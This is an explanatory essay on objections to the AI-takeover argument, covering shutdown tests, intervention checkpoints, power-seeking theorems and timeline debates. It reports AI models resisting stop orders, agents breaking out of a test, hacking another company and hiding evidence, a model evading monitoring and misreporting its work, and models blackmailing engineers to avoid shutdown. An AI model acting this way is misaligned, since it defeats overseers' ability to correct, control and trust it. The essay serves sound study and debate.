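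Some researchers would rather not rely on the AI's concern for people. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they keep running. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button to get extra moves. They learned to collect coins efficiently without favouring longer games. Thorstad objects that such an agent will often choose the short game even when the long one offers far more coins.

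### Do current AI agents stop when told?

Current AI agents sometimes go beyond the tasks people have authorised, and occasionally continue after being told to stop. FBC News reported in *OpenAI unveils Astra AI model with improved speed, new concerns* (2026) that OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test in July and hacked into another company's systems. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that seven current models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of stop requests, depending on the setting.

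Researchers disagree about what shutdown tests show. Thorstad examined an earlier study in which three leading models kept working about nine times out of ten instead of shutting down. He points out that the models had a task to finish, had no reason to think that stopping mattered, and could not have caused serious harm. An instruction to allow shutdown almost eliminated the resistance in two models, but the third still resisted 72% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down, or why. On this reading, the models resisted mostly because they were unsure which instruction took priority.

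Unclear instructions can't explain everything that Biyani and colleagues found, because some agents confirmed that a stop order was genuine and still carried on, in some cases citing unfinished work. Most models disobeyed more often when they couldn't check who had sent the order, and one model's rate of disobedience rose from 11.7% to 47.5% in one setting. Sometimes an agent should ignore an order from an unknown source. When models couldn't check, those that best obeyed genuine orders also tended to be the easiest to stop with fake ones, so an off switch that anyone can use is also a risk.

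None of this is good evidence of an AI trying to preserve itself, and the reasons an agent gives may not be its real ones. But an unfinished task can be reason enough for an agent to keep going, as it was for Omohundro's chess robot. Thorstad's complaint that the tests involved no serious harm also applies to the reassuring results. Obedience to more than 96% of stop orders during routine work doesn't establish that a much more capable agent would obey when it had a great deal to lose.

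### The Checkpoints for Intervention argument

Even if an AI could resist a shutdown, people would have many chances to step in before it came to that. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention argument and assemble it from the remarks of several critics. Steven Pinker's version is the shortest: the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues add that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips until machines ran the entire economy, which is a long way off. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

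1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints, people decide whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
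4. Therefore, people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work after someone has built a superintelligence. It could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise that they were about to create something dangerous and cooperate to stop everyone from doing so.

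People who worry about AI takeover doubt that humans would notice the danger and switch AI off. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, developers understand little of how the models work inside, and companies that profit from AI have a reason to play down the danger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading company joined it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once asked whether people would just turn the computers off, but in 2023 he said that AI poses an existential risk, although he was mainly worried about misuse.

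This assessment is convincing for an AI that is superhuman at nearly everything, but less so for the weaker systems that Carlsmith's version of the argument allows. People may well be able to shut down an AI that is brilliant at hacking but poor at persuasion, even after they have built it. The checkpoints are also more useful if progress is gradual. Rohin Shah expects AI to fail in smaller ways before it fails in ways that could cause extinction, and expects people to learn from the smaller failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how it will fail, so preparing for the worst case is prudent. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that Shah is wrong about what is likely.

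A recent incident supports both sides. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, and that OpenAI did not learn of it until a week later. The delay counts against the assumption that people would notice such behavior. Once it knew, the company paused the training of new models for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test environments more thoroughly, much as Shah would predict.

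In September, OpenAI also abandoned the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to a Reuters story that CNA ran as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) explains that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks and at reporting what it had done. OpenAI therefore recognised a problem before release and acted on it at some commercial cost. But the predecessor was already on sale, and OpenAI had warned that it sometimes tried to evade human monitoring.

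Cooperation between AI companies has been harder to find. OpenAI paused some of its work in August, just after its rival Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were good enough for work to continue at full speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. If one company decides not to build something dangerous, a competitor can still build it.

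### Would people switch off a system they depend on?

An off switch helps only if people are willing to use it, and they might hesitate even if the AI didn't resist or have a misaligned goal. Swoboda and colleagues point out that if an AI became part of power grids, financial networks and communications, shutting it down could cause widespread disruption.

The off-switch game can show why. In the earlier examples, switching the AI off was worth 0, which assumes that losing it would do no harm. Suppose instead that hospitals and banks rely on the AI, so switching it off is worth −25. A perfectly rational human would then leave it running even if its plan were certain to be worth −20. In general, people have reason to tolerate any harm from a system that is smaller than the harm of switching it off, and switching it off does more harm as they come to rely on it.

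Uncertainty makes it harder to decide to switch a system off. An administrator who shuts down a hospital's systems because of a false alarm causes visible harm and will have to answer for it, whereas one who waits for better evidence will usually turn out to have been right, because most alarms are false. Over time, a whole society could lose the practical ability to switch a system off even though every switch still worked, as in the gradual scenarios of lost control.

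People can make switching off AI less disruptive. A hospital can keep its older equipment working and have staff practise without the AI, and engineers can design systems that they can shut down one part at a time. These precautions are ordinary, but they cost money every year and show no benefit until something goes wrong. The objection that people could just unplug AI is much stronger in a society that takes them.

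### "It has no body"

Holding power over people eventually requires physical action. Factories need workers, power stations need repairs, and a computer can't put down a rebellion. In the best version of this objection, Richards and colleagues argue that an AI can do physical harm only if it has access to the right infrastructure, and that it has good reason to keep people alive for as long as it needs them to supply its electricity and chips. They compare humanity's value to AI with the value of oxygen-producing plants to humans.

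The idea that people could just control an AI or switch it off assumes that the AI is connected to very little. This is true of an AI that can only display text to a researcher in a locked room, although it could still try to talk the researcher into something. Agents that can send messages, spend money or run programs on other computers have many more ways to act. People already do a great deal without being present. A fraudster can empty a bank account from another continent, and a general can win a battle without firing a shot because other people carry out the orders. An AI could likewise pay people or deceive them into working for it, or take control of machines that already run on software.

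An AI's dependence on people makes early human extinction less likely, at least if the AI plans ahead and has the goal of staying in operation. This dependence offers less protection against takeover, which requires only lasting control. People depend on plants for oxygen, yet they breed them, fence them in and clear them away as they please. An AI that needed workers would have a reason to keep people alive and productive, but not to leave them in charge.

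The objection becomes weaker as automation spreads. While people still do most physical work, they could stop an AI by refusing to cooperate, if they recognised the threat and enough of them refused at once. In a fully automated economy, they would no longer have that power. Having no body therefore limits AI today, but how long that lasts depends on what people choose to automate.

### "Takeover stories give intelligence magical powers"

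Sceptics complain that whenever they raise an obstacle, someone replies that a superintelligence would find a way around it. Swoboda and colleagues' assessment of the checkpoints is open to this complaint. Their superintelligence gets past every safeguard largely because they define it as better than people at nearly everything, including finance, hacking and planning ahead. Nobody has shown that people could build a system with all of these abilities at once.

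There are also limits that intelligence can't overcome. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year, because tiny errors in today's measurements grow too large. A new medicine needs trials, which take time. A hacker can't reach a computer over the internet if it isn't connected to any network. If an AI thinks better than people but has no more information, time or access than they do, these limits may be enough to stop it.

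People begin with control of the electricity, the buildings, the laws and the armed forces, so an AI would have to overcome a very large handicap to take over. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that switching off an advanced AI might be no easier than beating the program AlphaGo at Go, but Go players begin on nearly equal terms and can both see the whole board. Even the strongest chess program would lose to a beginner if it started with only its king. Advocates of the takeover argument have to explain how an AI could overcome its handicap, beyond saying that it would be smarter.

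AI systems can get around human control by ordinary means. Software can run as thousands of copies at once, work through the night and share what it learns. If its developers also give it access to networks and money, it can use the same methods as criminals and spies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used only ordinary hacking, and they tried to hide the evidence. That was one break-in at one company, and people stopped it, so it was very far from a takeover. But it shows that an AI can get past some human safeguards without being a superintelligence.

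## Would an AI without feelings or desires have any reason to take over?

An AI that could get past human safeguards would still need a reason to try. People seize power out of fear, greed, ambition or hatred, and a computer program doesn't seem to have any of these. Many sceptics therefore accept that a very capable AI could do great damage but see no reason why it would. Some say that a machine can't want anything unless it is conscious. Others say that only evolution produces a drive to dominate, that real intelligence would bring moral understanding, or that AI is a tool and has no goals.

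### Consciousness, emotion and goals

The word "want" covers several things that usually occur together in people but can come apart in machines.

| Property | What it means | Familiar example | Does the takeover argument need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | It feels like something to be the system | A person notices a toothache | No |
| Emotion | A feeling such as fear or anger pushes behaviour in some direction | A startled horse bolts | No |
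| Goal-directed behaviour | The system picks actions for where they lead, and changes them when something gets in the way | A satnav finds another route when a road closes | Yes |

A satnav has no feelings, but when a road is closed, it compares the remaining routes and picks the fastest. It would do the same if ten more roads closed. It is harmless because it models only roads and can only give directions. The takeover argument requires this kind of behaviour, but not feelings, in a system with a much broader model of the world and many more ways to act.

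The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a stronger objection. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote his complaint that worried people confuse recent progress in one part of AI with the enormous task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". If taking over required a will, and having a will required sentience, then an AI without sentience could not take over. In defense of this view, one might argue that only a being that can feel satisfied or frustrated has desires. Philosophers disagree about that, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite an argument that current language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions. But an AI that reliably picks the actions that lead to some outcome is just as hard to stop whether or not people say it desires that outcome.

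Consciousness would matter more if complicated planning were impossible without it. But AI agents already plan and finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so either they are conscious or this much planning doesn't require consciousness. A takeover would require far more planning, and perhaps some ability that these agents lack, but there is no obvious reason why that ability would depend on feelings.

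A lack of emotion is also only partly reassuring. An AI without anger or greed would also lack the pity and guilt that keep most people from being cruel, and it would not become afraid or impatient.

### "Only evolution produces a drive to dominate"

Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun have both argued that people who fear AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. On this view, people compete for status and territory because, over many generations, those who won left more children. The drive to dominate is an adaptation that some species have and others lack, and it doesn't come with intelligence. AI systems didn't evolve through this kind of competition, so they argue that anyone who expects them to seize power is assuming they have a human drive.

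The objection is right that an AI need not want to dominate for its own sake. Plenty of brilliant people have no wish to run anything. But in the takeover argument, power is a means to other goals, and people often pursue means they don't enjoy. A scientist who loathes committees may still join one to protect her research budget.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cited LeCun, Pinker and Melanie Mitchell on the possibility that people worry about AI only because they imagine it as human. They then looked for power-seeking in a mathematical model that contains no psychology.

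### A choice with four outcomes

In a small example of their reasoning, a system can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or continue and then choose among three others, A, B and C. Nobody knows anything about its goal, so each of the four outcomes gets a random number for how much the goal favours it. The numbers are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties practically never happen. The system then does whatever leads to the outcome with the highest number.

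Suppose shutting down gets 0.6, A gets 0.2, B gets 0.9 and C gets 0.4. The system continues and chooses B. It would shut down only if shutting down had the highest of the four numbers. Because all four numbers come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest, so continuing is best in 3/4 of cases. With n later outcomes instead of three, continuing is best in n/(n+1) of cases. That is 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine.

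The system in this example usually does better by continuing to run, because most of the outcomes are available only if it does. It places no value on running for its own sake, and nothing in the example resembles fear or ambition.

The result also holds without random numbers. Any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutting down gets the highest value in six of them, and the system does better to continue in the other eighteen. Turner and colleagues proved similar results for much larger environments, including some where actions have uncertain effects. When they write that "most" goals favour an action, they mean most ways of shuffling the same values among the possible outcomes.

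"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by how well a system could do on average across many possible goals. If the value of each outcome is a separate random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, a system that has shut down averages 0.5, while a system that can still choose the best of A, B and C averages 0.75. In this sense, continuing to run is the power-seeking choice.

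Turner and colleagues also consider the video game *Pac-Man*. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends and the screen never changes again. If the maze and ghosts stay the same but points are awarded differently, the best player will usually still avoid the ghosts, because a living player still has thousands of other possibilities. Keeping options open can also mean being cautious. A robot crossing a room would tend not to smash a vase straight away, because it can't undo the damage later.

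So Pinker and LeCun are wrong if they mean that only evolution could give a system a reason to avoid being shut down. But the arithmetic doesn't show whether real AI systems will have such a reason.

### What the example assumes

The system in the example tends to favour continuing over shutting down only because it cares about what happens later and can choose among A, B and C. If it looked only one step ahead, it would compare being off with the moment just after continuing, and random values would favour each equally often. If it looked further ahead but A, B or C were chosen at random, continuing would be worth the average of their three values. With a symmetric distribution, that average would beat the value of shutting down only half the time.

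In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires, and works out which choices those desires are likely to make rational. He finds that Sia would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency for her to seek survival, gather resources or improve herself.

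This is consistent with the 3/4 result because, in that example, staying on happens to keep more choices open. If an AI could stay on only by accepting a job doing one fixed thing forever, survival would bring no extra choices, and random desires would favour it only half the time. Gallow also points out that leaning towards a choice can be a very weak tendency. It may mean only that, given ten options, Sia has a more than one in ten chance of picking that one.

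Southan, Ward and Semler doubt even the part that Gallow accepts. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that an agent can be fully rational in how it pursues its goals without having to preserve them. If they are right, an AI might have no reason to stop its developers from retraining it.

Real AI systems are not perfect optimisers, but in a doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) extended the results to a wide range of other ways of making decisions. For example, a system might accept any outcome above some threshold and pick at random among those that qualify. By symmetry, it would still end up shut down only a quarter of the time.

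The assumption about goals is much harder to defend, because developers don't choose an AI's goals at random and can train it to stop when asked. To see how much this training could matter, suppose again that the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that training then adds to the value of stopping on request. The table shows how often continuing would still be best.

| Later outcomes | No training to stop | Training adds 0.5 | Training adds 1 |
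|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 27% | 0% |
| 9 | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| 99 | 99% | 49% | 0% |

If training adds 0.5 to the value of stopping, continuing is best in at most half of cases, however many outcomes there are. If it adds 1, the system always stops. The answer therefore depends mostly on how strongly training favours stopping, and whether that preference persists in situations training didn't cover. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good goals, but thought it might be hard to find ones that don't reward some harmful kind of power-seeking.

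### Why counting goals predicts so little

Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the system does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. By the same reasoning, developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Similarly, if the four-outcome example counted nine different ways of being off, continuing would be best in only 3 of 12 cases, or 25%.

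A natural reply is that a sensible system would recognize that all nine ways of being off are equivalent. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the original argument. If the number of ways of being off makes no difference to a system, then shutdown being a single outcome is little evidence about whether the system will resist it.

Thorstad thinks the number of options matters little, as in his example of the unattended snake. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, so most ways of shuffling his values among these options would make him a criminal, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly avoided becoming one.

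Turner came to doubt that his theorems mattered much. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and regrets the thousands of hours he spent proving theorems about power-seeking. Part of his reason is that people misunderstand what a reward does. A reward controls how strongly the training program adjusts the numbers inside the network. The finished system doesn't necessarily pursue the reward, so a theorem about which rewards would make power useful doesn't show what the system will try to do.

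He also quotes an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers from a set of solved problems. A vast number of rules give the right answer to every problem in the set and the wrong answer to nearly every other problem. The share of rules that work on new problems is too small for standard software to calculate. Networks do learn to add, although someone who only counted rules would predict that they fail on new problems. Training strongly favours some rules over others, so the number of bad possibilities is a poor guide to what training will produce.

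This is a convincing objection to counting, but it doesn't show that training will find good goals. The agent that hoarded keys also learned a simple, general goal from its training, but it was the wrong one. Turner's essay is also limited to language models that developers train on text and then adjust lightly using people's ratings. He doubts that a dangerous schemer will emerge from these models, but explicitly leaves out systems that developers train to be autonomous agents.

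In the discussion below the essay, a reader asked about systems trained for a very long time to get results in many different environments. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce it, although he didn't think disaster would follow by default. Another reader observed that AI had already moved beyond the methods Turner had in mind. As of late 2026, developers routinely train AI by grading its attempts at long tasks, so his reassurance applies to much less of the AI that companies now sell.

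These criticisms don't refute a weaker claim. Shutting down will usually set back an AI's goals if those goals reach into the future, the AI can control what happens next, and it has no strong enough reason to stop when asked. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) also present power-seeking as something to expect only under certain assumptions.

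Even then, avoiding shutdown is far from disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues suspected that the best strategies would often involve gathering resources at other agents' expense, but said they did not yet formally understand when or why this would disempower anyone. Cappelen and colleagues compare AI to a country that seeks power but doesn't wipe out every rival, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that removing humans could reduce an AI's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

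### "A truly intelligent AI would see that killing is wrong"

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Swoboda and colleagues quote her as an example of scepticism in the media. Many people share her intuition, because it seems odd to call a machine superintelligent if it can master physics but can't grasp something most children know.

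A superintelligent AI would surely understand human morality, but according to the orthogonality thesis, even a system that understood it perfectly could pursue something else. Similarly, a skilled con artist knows exactly what will hurt his victims and uses that knowledge to rob them.

Some philosophers believe that anyone who truly recognises a moral duty feels at least some motivation to fulfil it. If they are right, and if moral truths exist, great intelligence might make an AI more moral. But people might not like the result, because an AI that discovered the truth about ethics might conclude that humans have no special right to run the planet, given how they treat other animals.

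A more practical version of Mitchell's view doesn't depend on intelligence producing morality by itself. Developers train AI systems for particular tasks rather than picking them at random from all possible systems. Even Gallow, who assumes random desires for the sake of argument, considers it a fair objection that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task than something bizarre.

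Thorstad tested this with a well-known scenario by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In it, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living human tumours so that it can test millions of drugs at once. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. GPT-4o suggested sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to save time, it refused on the grounds that the point was to save lives and prevent suffering.

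Russell's story is therefore a poor description of current language models, which don't take a badly worded request literally while ignoring everything else people care about. But a short conversation can test only what a model says it would do. A better test would give the model a reason to behave badly and the means to do so.

### Do models trained on human writing absorb human values?

Pinker and LeCun rightly point out that AI didn't evolve, but language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who did. Much of that writing shows people keeping promises, helping strangers and explaining why murder is wrong, and an optimist might expect models to absorb these values. People also write about blackmail, revenge and fear of death, and models learn from that too.

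In fictional dilemmas that Anthropic used as tests, models from across the industry sometimes chose to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). According to Anthropic's summary, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Any of these models could have explained why blackmail is wrong. *How Anthropic aligns its models*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, attributes the behaviour to the model's initial training on text. Later training had mostly covered ordinary chat, so it did not correct the behaviour in situations where the model could take actions.

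The 96% comes from a situation the researchers built in which bad behaviour was tempting, so it is not an estimate of how often AI blackmails people in real life. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point of the exercise was to have something visceral to describe to policymakers. Still, the exercise shows that reading a great deal about ethics was not enough to keep the AI from behaving badly.

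Further training then largely solved the problem on this test. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. Kutasov and colleagues used older Claude models to test which kinds of training work best. In one experiment, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though the model itself faced no dilemma in this training. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

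Training the model on cases that closely resembled the test improved its score on the test but not its behaviour in separate audits. This suggests that a model can learn to pass a test of values without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere. Methods that taught the model why some actions are better than others were more successful, and what it learned carried over to situations that looked quite different.

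Mitchell's optimism is therefore partly justified. Models learn a great deal about human values, and good training can make them act on those values in unfamiliar situations. But they don't automatically act on what they learn, and training that works on one test may fail elsewhere. This matters most for takeover, because nobody can safely give a powerful AI a real opportunity to take over to see what it does.

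### "AI is a tool, not an agent"

Gallow states this objection well, although he sets it aside. He asks why a superintelligent system couldn't play chess, write emails, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of it. Most technology does its job without wanting anything, and he sees no obvious reason why smart technology should be different.

The objection is out of date as a description of today's AI. The leading models of late 2026 carry out long tasks as agents. Someone gives the agent an objective, and it makes a plan, uses other software, checks its results and tries something else when the plan fails. It may feel nothing, and it may have no goal left when the work is done, but during the task it does much more than a calculator.

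The objection is much stronger as a proposal for how to build AI. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a collection of separate services. One service might design a drug molecule, another check it for side effects, and a third plan a trial. Each would do a limited job with limited resources and then stop. Together they might be more capable than any human research team, but no single system would pursue the overall goal.

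Developers could also restrict the goal itself. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. This agent has no reason to invent new technology or hoard resources, because doing so would delay the milk.

However, a narrow goal isn't always safe. The system in Russell's cancer story also had a single, urgent goal, but extra power is very useful for curing cancer, whereas it is useless for fetching milk. To remove the reason to seek power, developers need to keep the task small as well as the goal narrow, and each way of doing so has a drawback.

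| Design | Why the system would have little use for power | What users give up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate services | Each one finishes a limited job and stops | People have to connect the services and check the results |
| A narrow goal and a small task | Gathering resources would only delay the job | Help with large projects |
| A short-term goal | Nothing after the deadline counts | Long-range planning by the AI |

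These costs are the main reason to doubt that companies will keep using such designs. Suppose a business uses an AI tool to deal with a late delivery. An employee asks it for a draft email, checks the draft, sends it, waits for the supplier's answer and then asks the tool what to do next. An agent could handle the whole exchange overnight. Every step that needs a person takes time and adds to the wage bill, so customers will pay for AI that needs fewer such steps. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed economic value among the reasons to expect goal-directed AI, even though she was looking for weaknesses in the argument for AI risk.

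A collection of separate services could also turn into an agent by accident. If a company adds a program that chooses which service to run next, stores the results and keeps going until it reaches a target, the combination pursues a goal even though none of its parts does. Turner, who rejects many of the usual arguments about AI risk, similarly worries that people will add software to language models to turn them into agents and then tell them to complete large projects. He also quotes the AI researcher Stella Biderman, who thinks that if an AI tries to take over the world, it will be because somebody deliberately built it to.

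Several versions of the tool objection are sound. Plenty of AI systems are tools, including those that translate a page or classify a protein, and they give no reason to fear a takeover. An agent whose goals end with a small task also has little to gain from lasting power. And people could decide to use agents only where the benefits are large and a person can easily check the work, but companies would have to keep to that decision while their competitors sold something more convenient.

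## Is AI takeover too distant, or a distraction from worse problems?

A person can accept that companies will build capable AI agents with goals of their own and still see no reason to act. They may think that takeover is decades away, or that climate change matters more. They may also think that the real danger is people using AI, and that talk of extinction mostly helps the companies that sell AI. These objections depend much more on forecasts, values and politics than on how developers build an AI.

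### "Not yet"

"Not yet" is a good reason to do nothing now only if very capable AI will not arrive soon, people will get a warning before it does, and preparation can wait until that warning.

Informed people disagree about how soon AI could take over. In November 2025, two groups with opposite expectations published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. One group, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and improves very quickly. The other group, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had explained why they expect slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

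Three *AI 2027* authors gave a median forecast for strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), the year by which they thought it was as likely as not to exist. They used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper.

| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
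| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

These forecasts shouldn't be given much weight, because they come from three colleagues rather than a survey of experts, and their dates slipped by two to four years in about seven months. But forecasts can also be too cautious. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, yet AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics during 2026. Carlsmith's version of the takeover argument also requires less than strong AGI, since an AI could be superhuman at hacking and still fail at ordinary office work.

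People might also get little warning. In their statement for Asterisk, both groups expected AI to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss, and wanted governments to watch for rapid gains in AI ability that a company kept secret.

A warning also helps only if people recognise it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who in early March 2020 described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others thought very bad scenarios were unlikely, even if they could not say exactly why. Both groups had access to much the same evidence but disagreed about what it meant.

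Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. But the astronomers knew exactly what to measure, and there is no agreed measurement that would rule AI takeover in or out.

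Whether preparation can wait depends on how long it takes. If safeguards take ten years to develop and the warning comes three years before the danger, people have to start seven years before the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor object that early preparation may aim at the wrong thing. In their analogy, it made sense at the start of the Industrial Revolution to prepare for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity would have been futile. The AI Futures Project responds with the example of antibiotics. Doctors overprescribed them for decades, and as a result some bacteria now resist almost all of them. In July 2026 the group called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

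The two sides agree much more about what to do now. Both want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test the models, and governments to employ people who understand the technology. These measures are useful whether strong AGI arrives in 2030 or 2080, so believing it is far off is a poor reason to delay them. It is a better reason to delay expensive measures that would help against only one hypothetical kind of AI.

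### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" is the fullest case for expecting slow change and trusting ordinary institutions to contain the risk. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They also don't oppose all regulation. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, their argument does not extend to laws on harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

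They divide progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations slowly adapt. Each stage takes time, so a sudden advance in the laboratory changes the world only gradually. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers to benefit from it.

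Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Even where mistakes do little harm, many people can use AI but only for a small part of their work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), still thought that people were adopting it in "the most normal way imaginable".

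Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities may keep growing indefinitely. To stop those abilities from turning into power, they would give each system only the access its task needs, monitor it, and build in automatic cut-outs. They also expect bad systems to fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory. They argue that markets can help too. Uber and Cruise, which took more risks with self-driving cars, both left the business, while the more careful Waymo leads it. They acknowledge that social media went worse, with companies neglecting safety and regulators responding slowly. Their essay does not cover military AI.

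The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. While hospitals deliberated over official prediction tools, individual doctors began asking ChatGPT, and one study found that 76% used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that such figures mix serious uses with trivial ones. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

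Takeover risk depends more on how quickly AI companies, governments and armed forces adopt AI than on how quickly hospitals do. The AI Futures Project points out that AI companies face little regulation and already use their latest models in their own research. If that research speeds up enough, AI could become far more capable while hospitals are still running trials. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie outside the AI, where a better design can't remove them. But they admit in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends their framework only "unless and until" such a break happens. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation and listed the prospects of self-improvement among the things that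 need better evidence.

More importantly, Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker who wants to use AI to cause harm doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Neither would a misaligned AI. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had broken out of a test, so slow adoption by businesses could not have prevented the hack. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence about jobs and economic growth, but much weaker evidence about takeover. Their case against takeover depends on controlling AI systems and on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

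### "Other problems matter more"

This objection combines three questions: how bad a problem could get, how soon people need to act, and how much one more person or dollar would achieve. A problem can rank high on one and low on another. The death of the Sun is an enormous problem, but nobody needs to act on it now. A leaking roof is a small problem that gets worse every week. After a famous disaster, one more volunteer may achieve little because there are already more than anyone can use.

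An invented example shows how much the last question matters. Suppose that spending $100 million on AI safety would lower the chance of human extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives on average, at $125 each. If a good health charity saves a life for $5,000, the same money would save 20,000 people there. AI safety would then save 40 times as many lives, even without counting future generations. But it would save fewer than the charity if the $100 million lowered the risk by less than one in 400,000, and nobody can measure a change that small. Two people who agree about the size of the risk can therefore reasonably support different causes.

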